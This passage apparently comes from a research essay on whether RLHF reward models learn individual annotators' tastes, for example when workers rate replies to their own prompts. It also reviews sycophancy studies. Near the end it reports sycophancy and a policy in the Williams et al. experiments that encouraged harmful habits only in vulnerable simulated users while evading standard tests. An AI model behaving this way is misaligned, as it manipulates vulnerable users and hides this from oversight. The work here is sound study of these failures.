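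More recent public datasets tend to take their prompts from people who have no role in the rating. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, uses prompts from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and three to five of them judged each comparison independently. The researchers averaged the three judgements that agreed most, and discarded the comparison if even those were far apart. One rater's unusual taste therefore has little influence on a label. The WildChat users are presumably as recognizable here as they were to Patel and colleagues' classifier, but recognizing them doesn't identify the raters.

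Wang and colleagues also avoided the problem of which response the author should reply to. They took finished conversations, replaced the chatbot's earlier answers with new ones from other models, and asked raters to judge only the last response. The history therefore doesn't include a rater's previous choices, but a user's follow-up question may refer to an answer that was replaced.

Researchers often use MultiPref to study disagreement between annotators. It has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them subject experts, according to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026). *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports 5,323 distinct prompts and four judgements per comparison, so at most one of the four annotators can have written the prompt. An even split would give each annotator about 184 judgements,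 though Huang and colleagues found that some had made very few.

Having several raters per comparison also shows where they disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators favoured different responses, and not just weakly, in 24% of the comparisons in HelpSteer2, the predecessor of Nvidia's dataset. When a comparison has a single rater, as in Anthropic's data, the label doesn't show whether others would have chosen differently.

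| Dataset | Who writes the prompt | Who rates | Raters per judgement | Rater IDs public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworker | The same crowdworker | 1 | None known |
| PRISM | Participant | The same participant | 1 | Yes, pseudonymous |
| Sparrow, rule-breaking task | Participant | The same participant | 1 | None known |
| Sparrow, preference task | Language model | Paid participants | Unclear | None known |
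| InstructGPT, customer prompts | OpenAI customers | About 40 contractors | Mostly 1 | None known |
| InstructGPT, contractor prompts | Contractors | Contractors, perhaps sometimes the author | Mostly 1 | None known |
| LaMDA, quality and safety | Crowdworkers | Other crowdworkers | 5 for quality, 3 for safety | None known |
| HelpSteer2 | ChatGPT users | Hired annotators | 3 to 5 | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | ChatGPT users | Hired annotators | 3 to 5 | None known |
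| MultiPref | Not the raters, with at most one exception per comparison | 227 annotators | 4 | Yes |

### What the public can't see

The information in the last column limits what outsiders can check. With identifiers, anyone can count each person's contributions and test whether people differ consistently. Huang and colleagues say that many open preference datasets don't include them. For HelpSteer2, they had to treat each position in a comparison's list of judgements as if it were one person. They acknowledge that this adds noise, since the first judgements on two comparisons may come from different people.

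Less is public about the companies with the most widely used assistants. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, directly or through vendors. None of the three is known to have disclosed, for its current models, whether the specialists write the prompts they rate, how many people see each comparison, or how much of the work the busiest specialists do. If preference data is a competitive advantage, as Lambert says, the companies have a reason to keep these details private. The Anthropic procedure is more than four years old and may no longer apply.

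It is easier to tell whether the rater wrote the prompt when ratings come from the public. On websites where visitors type a question and vote between two chatbots' answers, the voter wrote the prompt. The same is true of the comparison mode in chat products that *Users as Annotators* examines. These services have far more raters than any hired workforce, and most raters presumably write little text each, though a few may write a great deal, as some WildChat users did.

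### Why a few prolific authors are easiest to recognize

To exploit a rater's identity, a reward model has to recognize the person and learn what that person likes. InstructGPT had few raters and each rated a lot, but customers wrote most of the prompts, so the writing in those prompts gave no direct clue to the rater. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, but there were 1,500 of them, with a few dozen ratings each. Anthropic's workers wrote the prompts they rated, and they rated thousands of them.

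Bai and colleagues report the 20 Anthropic workers' share of comparisons only as of when they selected the workers, so any estimate of each worker's output is rough. If that share held for all 86,000 comparisons of the first round, the 20 would have averaged about 3,400 comparisons each, in about 860 conversations. Patel and colleagues' classifier learned from only sixteen prompts per person, so even PRISM's participants, with eighteen messages each, may be fairly easy to tell apart.

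Learning their tastes is another matter. Suppose a rater picks the shorter response 55% of the time. An estimate of that rate from n independent choices has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the true rate. For 50 choices this is about 7 percentage points, so the estimate can't distinguish the rater from someone who flips a coin. For 3,400 choices it is about 0.9 points, and the preference is unmistakable. A reward model trained on PRISM might therefore recognize many participants without having seen enough of their choices to know what any one of them wants. The limit is weaker if people who write alike also have similar tastes. The model could then learn from all of them together, and no single person would need to be prolific.

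Own-prompt conversations also contain a record of what the rater picked before. Take Ines and Dragan again, with milder tastes: on pairs of one short and one long answer, she picks the short one 60% of the time and he picks it 40% of the time. They rate equally many conversations, and this time their writing is indistinguishable. If the three answers already in a conversation are all short, the probability that Ines is the rater is

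0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77,

and the probability that the next pick will be short is 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0.4, or about 55%. Without the history it would be 50%. The gain is about half of what a model would get from knowing for certain that Ines is rating, which would put the figure at 60%. A reward model can make this prediction without identifying anyone, simply by learning that short answers tend to follow short answers.

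Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's reward models were slightly more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation than on later ones, where accuracy stayed about the same. If seeing more of a worker's messages and choices helped the models much, we would expect accuracy to rise as the conversation went on. But this is only weak evidence that the extra text doesn't matter, because later choices may be harder to predict for unrelated reasons, and a worker's opening message may already contain most of what the model can use.

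## What a reward model gains by knowing the rater

A prolific annotator's conversations give a reward model enough text to recognize the annotator and enough choices to learn their preferences. Learning these preferences helps only if raters differ in ways that change their choices, which is the third premise of the argument that a chatbot could learn to please its raters. The size of these differences limits how much any model could gain.

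### The most that identity can add

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, work out this limit with a game. A player sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. A rater is then drawn at random, and the player wins if the rater prefers the same response. Let z be the chance that a given rater prefers the first response, and let E stand for the average over raters. A player who doesn't know which rater is coming can do no better than bet on the response that more raters prefer, while a player who does know can bet on that rater's own favourite. Their best winning rates are

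without the rater: max( E z, 1 − E z )

with the rater: E max( z, 1 − z ).

The second is never lower than the first. It is higher only if raters lean in opposite directions on the same comparison.

Suppose Ines and Dragan rate equally often, and every comparison is between a longer and a shorter response. Dragan picks the longer one 90% of the time and Ines 30% of the time. The longer response therefore wins 60% of comparisons overall, so a model that can't identify the rater does best by always predicting it, with 60% accuracy. A model that can identify the rater can predict the longer response for Dragan, with 90% accuracy, and the shorter one for Ines, with 70% accuracy, which averages to 80%.

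A reward model has to infer the rater from the text and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it identifies the correct rater 80% of the time. When it infers Dragan, the longer response wins with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. When it infers Ines, the longer response wins with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the model predicts the shorter one and is right 58% of the time. Overall, it is right 68% of the time.

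| How often the model identifies the rater correctly | Accuracy on comparisons | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flip) | 60% | 0.673 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.665 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.604 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.468 |

In the second row, accuracy hasn't changed. Until the model identifies the rater correctly two-thirds of the time, the longer response is still the better prediction, even when the model guesses Ines. But the loss, which training reduces, has already fallen slightly. A reward model can therefore benefit from a weak cue to the rater's identity before any test of accuracy would show it.

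Knowing the rater can also reduce the loss without improving accuracy. If Ines picked the longer response 60% of the time instead of 30%, both raters would usually pick the longer one, and the best accuracy would be 75% with or without their names. Knowing the names would still reduce the loss from 0.56 to 0.50, because the model could predict Dragan's choices with more confidence than Ines's. The score gap between longer and shorter responses would be larger on Dragan's prompts.

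A second limit comes from people's inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If the two choices are independent, this fits a person who picks a favoured response 80% of the time on every comparison, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It also fits someone who has a fixed opinion on 36% of comparisons and chooses at random on the rest. A model with perfect knowledge of the person would predict their choices correctly 80% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second. Any other mix of firm and weak preferences that gives 68% agreement would fall in between. With so few repeated comparisons, the 68% could easily be five points too high or too low.

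The same arithmetic applies to two different people with identical tastes. If they are as inconsistent as these ten, they will agree only 68% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% of choices, which is not far below that. The two figures come from different tasks and small samples, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement was due to taste, but inconsistency alone could account for a large part of it.

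### Personal information in PRISM

PRISM is a good dataset for measuring the gain in practice, because it records who gave each score and its participants rated answers to their own prompts. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM responses to opening messages. They described each response by features such as length, use of lists, relevance to the prompt and whether it contained refusal language. They then trained a pooled model, which applies the same weights to everyone, and it correctly predicted which of two responses a participant had scored higher for 65.8% of pairs in conversations it had not seen.

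They next measured how accuracy changed when they added information about the person. Most additions had no detectable effect or made predictions worse. Adding demographics and experience with chatbots lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. Using feature weights fitted to the participant's own other conversations, which come closest to modeling that rater's taste, changed it by −0.02 points. The largest gain was 0.13 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24), from participants' written feedback, such as requests for shorter or longer answers. The interval isn't adjusted for the twelve comparisons they made, so even this gain could be due to chance. Replacing the pooled model with a more flexible one that used no information about individuals added 1.11 points.

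The pooled model was not given the prompt's text, so it cannot have inferred who was asking. Its lack of improvement when given personal information therefore isn't evidence that it already had that information.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu did find lasting differences between people, however, in the weight they gave to five of twelve features, using a statistical model that separates variation between people from variation between one person's conversations. The differences were largest for length, which was also the feature most strongly associated with high scores, even under PRISM's 50-word limit, which models often exceeded. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation across people of 0.17, in units of each person's own spread of ratings. These differences in the weight on length remained after they accounted for some people habitually writing longer prompts, which increase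 everyone's preference for long answers.

Each person's taste was hard to measure because the median participant had only six conversations. When the team split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021. The team then simulated participants whose tastes differed as much as the statistical model implied, gave them the same number of conversations, and got correlations between 0.006 and 0.044. Doubling the differences raised the correlations to at most 0.133. With so few conversations each, PRISM would give similar results whether or not its participants had distinct tastes, so its near-zero gain is weak evidence about a worker with hundreds of conversations.

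More data per person would not necessarily produce a large gain, though. If the length weights follow a bell curve, only about 9% of people have a negative weight and would score the shorter of two otherwise equal responses higher. Everybody else prefers the longer one to varying degrees, and the strength of that preference alone doesn't change the best prediction. Suppose two responses differ by one standard deviation in length, and everything else about them is random noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, roughly in line with the ratings. Always predicting the longer response is then right about 57.5% of the time, and knowing every participant's exact weight raises this to about 57.9%. Using several features together could add more, and so could accounting for tastes that twelve simple features miss.

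Chen, Zheng and Zhu's results fit the distinction between accuracy and loss. Personal feature weights reduced the squared error in predicting scores but rarely changed which response ranked higher. The model could therefore learn something about an individual even from a few conversations.

### Giving people a model trained on their own ratings

Predicting old scores is an indirect test. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back two years later to try a model trained on their own ratings. Of the original 1,500 participants, 530 took part. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, unchanged. The second was the same model trained on everyone's PRISM preferences by direct preference optimization. The third had the same training plus ten learned vectors for each participant,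 inserted before the prompt, so that it could respond differently to each person. The fourth received a written description of the participant instead.

After the opening message, participants chose the model with personal vectors 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the unchanged model 22.0%, and the model with a written description 17.7%. The difference between the top two was at the edge of statistical significance, and it was not significant when participants ranked the models after whole conversations. On a 100-point scale, training on pooled preferences added 4.33 points over no training, and personal vectors added another 1.46. Roughly three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general liked.

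The difference may be small because people want much the same thing, because the 46 or so ratings from each person were too few to learn from, or because the pooled model had already done some of the personalizing. Kirk, Liu and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model trained on everybody's data can learn preferences that depend on the kind of prompt. An annotator's prompts could reveal the annotator's taste this way. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the other two because it didn't include a pooled model with the link between prompts and raters broken.

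Preferences may also have changed over the two years, although 92% of the participants agreed that the description of their preferences they had written in 2023 still applied. Inconsistency mattered here too. When the team converted each person's scores for the four models into a ranking and compared it with the ranking that person gave explicitly in the same session, the top choice matched only 68.8% of the time.

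Some of what the models learned was unwelcome. Both fine-tuned models were more verbose, and a language model that graded the conversations scored them half a point higher on a ten-point sycophancy scale. With length and three other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more points of participant preference. A model can learn a preference for agreement that most raters share without recognizing individual raters.

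### Why some studies find larger gains

Other research on annotators' identities reports gains many times larger than PRISM's. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the BERT language model to predict the label that a particular annotator gave to a particular text. They gave the model a learned vector for each annotator, a second vector summarizing the annotator's labels on other texts, or both. The table compares their best results on three datasets with PRISM's.

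| Judgement | Raters | Judgements per rater | Accuracy without rater | Accuracy with rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text, five labels | 1,481 | 41 on average | 47.1% | 64.6% |
| Emotion in a text, four labels | 82 | 2,361 on average | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Which of two texts is funnier, or a tie | 1,059 | 133 on average | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| Which chatbot response scored higher (PRISM) | 1,309 | six conversations (median) | 65.8% | 65.9% |

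The sentiment result shows that knowing the rater can sometimes help a lot even with few judgements per person. But much of that gain probably comes from people's habits when they label texts one at a time, such as calling most things neutral, which a few dozen labels are enough to reveal. Deng and colleagues' vector of past labels, which records little besides these habits, raised accuracy on the sentiment data to 62.9% by itself. Comparisons don't allow this kind of gain. Their options are "first" and "second", which mean nothing apart from the responses shown, and a reward model scores each response separately, so it can't learn that someone tends to click on the left and has to learn what the person likes. The humour dataset is closest to this, and the gain there was four points. People's sense of humour also probably varies more than their idea of a good answer to a factual question.

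For chatbot responses, the gain depends on how much the raters, real or simulated, disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models trained with and without user identities on three datasets. In one, a language model played users with deliberately opposed preferences, such as for simple or expert answers. On 98% of comparisons, at least 30% of these users disagreed with the majority, and knowing the user's identity helped greatly. In another, eight existing reward models played the users, and the models given identities again did much better.

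In the third dataset, human annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had done the most work. All the approaches had about the same accuracy, including the ordinary reward model that ignored identity, except for one method that performed badly on every dataset. Each of the five annotators matched the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time, though these figures are somewhat inflated because each person's vote counts toward the majority. This is the nearest published case to a company's small pool of prolific workers, and knowing the annotator's identity added little. However, taste matters less in judging summaries than in judging open conversation. Bai and colleagues noted that researchers and workers agreed less in their chat data than in the earlier work on summaries.

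Barreto and colleagues report large gains as well, also with simulated raters. Their reward model represents a response by a list of learned features φ(x, y) and gives each rater h a list of weights w, so that

r(x, y, h) = φ(x, y) · w(h).

All raters share the same features, but each has their own weights. After the model had learned the features, about thirty comparisons were enough to set a new rater's weights. If a real reward model works this way, it doesn't need thousands of choices from each rater. But those comparisons came from simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked thirteen properties, such as length or the number of adverbs, and always chose accordingly. Thirty choices from people who change their minds a third of the time contain much less information. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used other reward models as raters, but first removed every comparison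 in which two or fewer raters dissented. That is a sensible way to test the method, but it leaves out the ordinary comparisons on which people mostly agree.

The evidence from real people comparing chatbot answers or summaries therefore suggests that knowing the rater improves accuracy slightly. People worry about chat data in which raters write the prompts and each rater makes enough choices to reveal their preferences, but none of these studies had both features. PRISM's raters wrote the prompts, while the Reddit summaries dataset has enough choices from each rater.

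### Testing a reward model for rater-fitting

A reward model fits its raters when it predicts their choices better than those of similar people whose ratings it wasn't trained on. Two tests can reveal this, but each misses some cases.

The simplest test is to train the reward model twice on the same comparisons, once with an identifier for the rater and once without. If the identifier improves predictions on new comparisons, raters differ in a way the model can learn. Geva and colleagues did the same with identifiers for the people who wrote test questions.

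If identifying the rater doesn't improve a model's accuracy, the result is harder to interpret, partly because it depends on how the model receives the identifier. When Deng and colleagues wrote the annotator's number in front of the text, accuracy usually fell. On the sentiment data it fell from 47.1% to 39.2%, whereas their learned vectors raised it to 64.6%. Dong and colleagues also tested a reward model with the user's identity written into the prompt, and it failed to learn the tastes of users with opposed wishes, however much data it had. Someone who tried only written identifiers could wrongly conclude that the raters were all alike.

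With own-prompt rating, the prompt may also reveal the rater already, leaving the identifier with nothing to add. One way around this would be to repeat the test on models that can't see the prompt. If an identifier adds five points when the prompt is hidden but one point when it is visible, then raters differ, and the prompt was supplying most of the information about who they are.

The other test is a rater-disjoint split, in which the people who label the test set have labelled nothing in the training set. A test set drawn at random from the same data contains the same raters, so it rewards a model for having learned their habits. Barreto and colleagues call success on new comparisons by known raters intra-user generalization and success on new people inter-user generalization, and show why the second requires many raters. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population, each judge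 n comparisons. For a given model, the typical gap between its loss on this data and its loss on the whole population is at most roughly proportional to

√( (W / n + B) / m ),

where W is how much the loss varies between one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters, and B is how much the average loss varies between raters. (The full formula has an additional term that matters only when m is small.) More comparisons per rater shrink W / n, but B stays. With twenty raters, the gap remains even if each judges a million comparisons. For a fixed budget, the formula gives the smallest gap when every comparison comes from a fresh draw, so that hardly anyone judges more than one. Companies that rely on a few productive workers do nearly the opposite, usually for good practical reasons.

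Deng and colleagues' data provides a control for the disjoint split. Their annotators labelled existing texts, such as tweets, so the text gave no clue to who was labelling it. When the test annotators were new, the accuracy of the model without identities changed by less than 0.2 points on four of the five datasets with many annotators and fell by three points on the sentiment data. The learned vectors no longer helped, because the model had none for the new annotators.

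OpenAI tested InstructGPT's reward model on raters it hadn't learned from. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups that had produced similar amounts of data, trained a model with 6 billion parameters on four of them, and tested it on the fifth, rotating until every group had been left out. They report accuracies of 72.4% (±0.4) and 69.6% (±0.9), one for familiar groups and the other for new ones. The appendix assigns the higher figure to the new groups, which looks like a mistake, since a model has no obvious reason to predict new raters better than the ones it was trained on. If the figures were swapped, accuracy fell by about 2.8 percentage points on new raters.

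This drop of 2.8 points is modest, and it is weak evidence about whether models recognize individuals, because customers rather than contractors wrote most of the prompts. It more likely reflects a difference in average taste between the four groups and the fifth, as one would expect with about eight people per group. OpenAI screened its contractors, and the people it would have excluded, including many ordinary users, might be harder to predict.

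If the same split is run on own-prompt data, new raters come with new prompts. Accuracy could then fall because the model wasn't trained on those raters or because it wasn't trained on their subjects. Geva and colleagues faced a similar problem and had to check whether unseen workers' questions were merely harder. A cleaner design would keep the comparisons fixed. After Ines finishes her conversations, several other people would judge the same pairs of responses, and the reward model would predict both her choices and theirs. If it predicts hers better, and a model trained without her data does not, the first model has learned something specific to her. The second model is necessary because Ines may be easier to predict for other reasons, such as being careful. No company has published this test for a chat assistant.

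### What Anthropic's checks could detect

Bai and colleagues looked for overfitting in their 2022 assistant. They split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies to score highly with the first model. If a policy scored well by exploiting quirks that the first model had learned from its half, the second model should give it lower scores. The two models' scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher. Larger reward models were more robust.

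The check catches quirks that appear in only one half. If the halves were random samples of the comparisons, every prolific worker was in both. A worker who had made 3,400 comparisons would have had about 1,700 in each half, enough to estimate that worker's preference for short answers to within about 1.2 percentage points. Both models would have learned the preference, along with the spelling and subjects typical of the worker's prompts. A policy that gave short answers to prompts resembling that worker's would have scored well with both models, so the check would not have flagged it.

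Putting ten of the twenty most productive workers in each half would fix this. A policy that had learned to please the first ten would get no extra reward from the model trained on the other half, so the two models' scores would diverge earlier than with a random split. Some of that divergence would come from ordinary differences between the two groups' average tastes, so comparing it with the divergence from several random divisions of the workers would help to interpret it.

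Accuracy over the course of a conversation provides a weaker clue. Anthropic's reward models did not become more accurate as conversations went on, but learning about the rater from earlier choices might have improved them only slightly. In the milder version of the Ines and Dragan example, the two raters pick the short answer 60% and 40% of the time and write indistinguishably. After three choices, the best a model can do is predict whichever length has won more often, which is right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% with no earlier choices.

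So even two raters with fairly distinct tastes would produce a rise of only about three points by the fourth exchange, and that rise would disappear if later choices were a little harder to predict. The flat curve makes it unlikely that the models gained much from each additional message, as they might if raters were as opposed as Ines and Dragan in the first example, but it doesn't rule out smaller gains.

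Another result from the same study suggests that the reward models learned many preferences that everyone shares. On about 320 comparisons, the largest model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. This could happen if the model averaged over many inconsistent choices, but it would be unexpected if the model had mainly learned the workers' individual quirks. The sample was small, though, and the researchers may have found the responses' shared strengths easier to judge than the workers' personal needs. A model can also score mostly by what everyone likes while adjusting a little for the person who seems to be asking.

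## How a trained assistant can use cues about the person judging it

A reward model that adjusts its scores slightly for the person who seems to be asking can change the assistant's behaviour a lot, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever scores higher, even by a little. The adjustment can still look harmless, since it barely changes the reward model's accuracy. The premise that training makes models use whatever helps should therefore be tested separately on the policy.

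### How a small lean in the reward becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ).

Here π₀ is the starting policy, λ is the weight on the penalty for moving away from it, and ∝ means "proportional to". For a choice between a short and a long answer, the formula gives

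odds of short after training = odds before × exp( ( r(x, short) − r(x, long) ) / λ ).

Suppose the starting policy gives short answers half the time, whoever is asking. The reward model scores short answers 0.2 points higher than long ones on prompts typed in lower case, and 0.2 points lower on all others. It would learn this gap from raters who pick the short answer 55% of the time on lower-case prompts and 45% of the time on the rest. With λ = 0.1, the finished policy gives short answers to 88% of lower-case prompts and 12% of the others. Bai and colleagues used λ = 0.001, and under the formula that policy would give short answers to every lower-case prompt. Real training stops long before that, but with such a small penalty, the shift is limited mainly by the amount of training.

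How much training changes a behaviour also depends on the starting policy. With a small amount of optimization, the frequency of one kind of answer changes by roughly p(1 − p) · Δ / λ, where p is its starting frequency and Δ is the average gap in reward. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. Training can therefore easily shift habits that already vary, such as length, but has much less effect on behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows.

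This calculation does not include Ines or any list of workers. The policy only has to learn that short answers do well after prompts of a certain kind. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) gives a formal version, in which each user has a hidden type that affects the reward. A model can estimate the probability of each type, update the estimates after each user reply, and choose the response with the highest expected reward. A trained policy may behave as if it did this without computing the probabilities.

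Responding to a cue is therefore easier than identifying a person. "I think the capital is Sydney" reveals the asker's belief, whoever typed it. A model can use a missing apostrophe to predict the asker's tastes only if its training data contains many choices by people who leave out apostrophes. To fit Ines in particular, the policy needs cues that point to her more than to her colleagues. Most published experiments concern opinions and other explicit cues.

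### Agreeing with the person who asked

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%.

To find out whether human raters had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the worker's choice from these features:

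P(A preferred) = σ( α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ ),

where φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone mattered more. Workers also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

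The regression uses the same weights for every worker, so it measures shared tastes. It was right on 71.3% of unseen comparisons, while a reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right on about 72%. If the large model had gained much from recognizing individual workers, it should have done clearly better than a regression on 23 descriptions of the responses. But the test set had only 1,000 comparisons, so the regression's figure could easily be off by two points or more.

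In this data the user and the rater are the same worker, so a response that matches the user's views usually matches the rater's. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour such a response. They may like replies that support the user, whatever their own beliefs, or they may agree with what the reply says. If raters' own agreement matters much, having workers rate replies to their own prompts should make assistants more sycophantic than using independent raters does. Shapira and colleagues call this the author-coupling conjecture.

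Suppose 20% of a workforce believes a certain myth. Believers prefer a response that confirms the myth over one that corrects it 70% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. The people who state the myth in a prompt are believers, so if they rate the responses to their own prompts, the confirming response wins 70% of these comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.85 points above the correction. If raters are instead drawn at random from the whole workforce, the confirming response wins only 38% of the time, and the correction scores 0.49 points higher. If 80% of the workforce believed the myth, random raters would still favour the confirming response, 62% of the time. If raters simply like replies that support the user, it doesn't matter who does the rating.

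If the conjecture is right, having workers rate responses to their own prompts can do harm even if no model recognizes anyone's writing. The prompt states the worker's opinion, so the reward model only has to learn to agree with the prompt, and it can learn this from every worker's data.

Sharma and colleagues also tested independent raters. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment, and prepared a persuasive reply that agrees and another that explains the mistake. For each misconception, five crowd workers chose between the two replies, which gave 1,330 comparisons. None of the workers was the supposed user, and they could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 had judged more likely to be true. The persuasive replies were also unusually good, since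 the team had chosen each from 4,096 attempts.

So independent raters can reward sycophancy because they don't know the truth. It is unknown whether raters who held the belief themselves would have done so more often, because no raters in the experiment judged replies to their own prompts. A limited search found no study comparing the two arrangements.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly. It scored the persuasive reply above a bare denial such as "That seems wrong to me" 95% of the time, perhaps partly because a bare denial is a poor answer. It usually scored the full correction higher still, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive reply higher 45% of the time. When the team added only a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, the same reward model selected truthful responses more often.

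### What later studies add

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user expresses a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. To imitate the effect of training, they then drew several responses from a policy and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the rest, where it favoured correction.

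Recent experiments suggest that users like agreement, within limits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, both in hypothetical cases and in live chats about their own conflicts. If people mainly enjoyed having their own side confirmed, the gap should have been larger in the live chats, but it wasn't. However, participants may have imagined themselves in the hypothetical user's place, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

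In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants' ratings rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once replies became sycophantic.

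Assistants still tend to side with the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people discussed 30 decision tasks with a chatbot, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured what the person was already inclined to do.

A well-known failure at OpenAI also involved feedback from the people who wrote the prompts, on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal. However, the update contained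 other changes, and OpenAI described a model that flattered people in general, not one that had learned who liked flattery.

### When only a few users reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model can learn to treat a minority of users differently. They put Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, in simulated counselling conversations. Each opened with a short description of the user and a message about a problem such as gambling. Another copy of the model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. Most simulated users rated sound advice highly. A minority, whose descriptions marked them as easily influenced or too dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit.

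In each round, the team generated new conversations, then trained the policy on the top-rated sixteenth as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the policy learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't change with training, presumably because those tests don't contain the descriptions that set off the behaviour.

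Each of Anthropic's most prolific workers supplied more than 2% of the data, so a lack of data need not stop a policy from fitting one of them. But the training method used with the simulated users favours extremes. Only a sixteenth of conversations, about 6%, count as good examples, so if all conversations compete in one ranking, 2% of users can supply up to a third of those examples. Anthropic instead gave every comparison it kept the same weight. The simulated users also disagreed far more sharply than real raters seem to, since knowing the rater improves predictions of real people's choices only a little.

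The explicit descriptions turned out not to be essential. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of user, Williams and colleagues varied the cue:

- When the descriptions differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for the easily influenced and blue for the rest, the policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- When there were no descriptions and the messages gave few hints, the policy struggled to tell the users apart after one message but managed after two.
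- When the opening messages were identical too, only the user's later replies could help. The policy then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and in 20% of those with the others.

The colour result matters most for annotator artifacts because a favourite colour, like a missing apostrophe, has nothing to do with whether advice is good. The policy used the colour because it predicted the rating.

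These follow-ups may exaggerate what a policy could do with a rare user. Suppose a tailored reply gains as much reward with the right person as it loses with anyone else. Tailoring then raises expected reward only if the policy can be more than 50% sure that it has the right person. If half of all users are of that kind, any evidence that the current user is one of them is enough. If 2% are, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the evidence in the conversation must be more than 49 times as likely to come from such a user as from another. For a worker who supplied 5% of the data, it must be more than 19 times as likely. A description of someone's character easily provides evidence that strong, but an ambiguous message doesn't. Patel and colleagues' classifier often picked the right author from more than 800, which suggests that ordinary prompts sometimes provide it too.

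Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are generally less exposed to this kind of targeting than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. They name the Anthropic procedure as the main exception, since its workers talked to the model themselves.

### Writing style as the cue

A limited search found no study in which a policy learned one rater's tastes from that person's writing style. Research on style has instead examined groups of people and whether a model copies the way they write.

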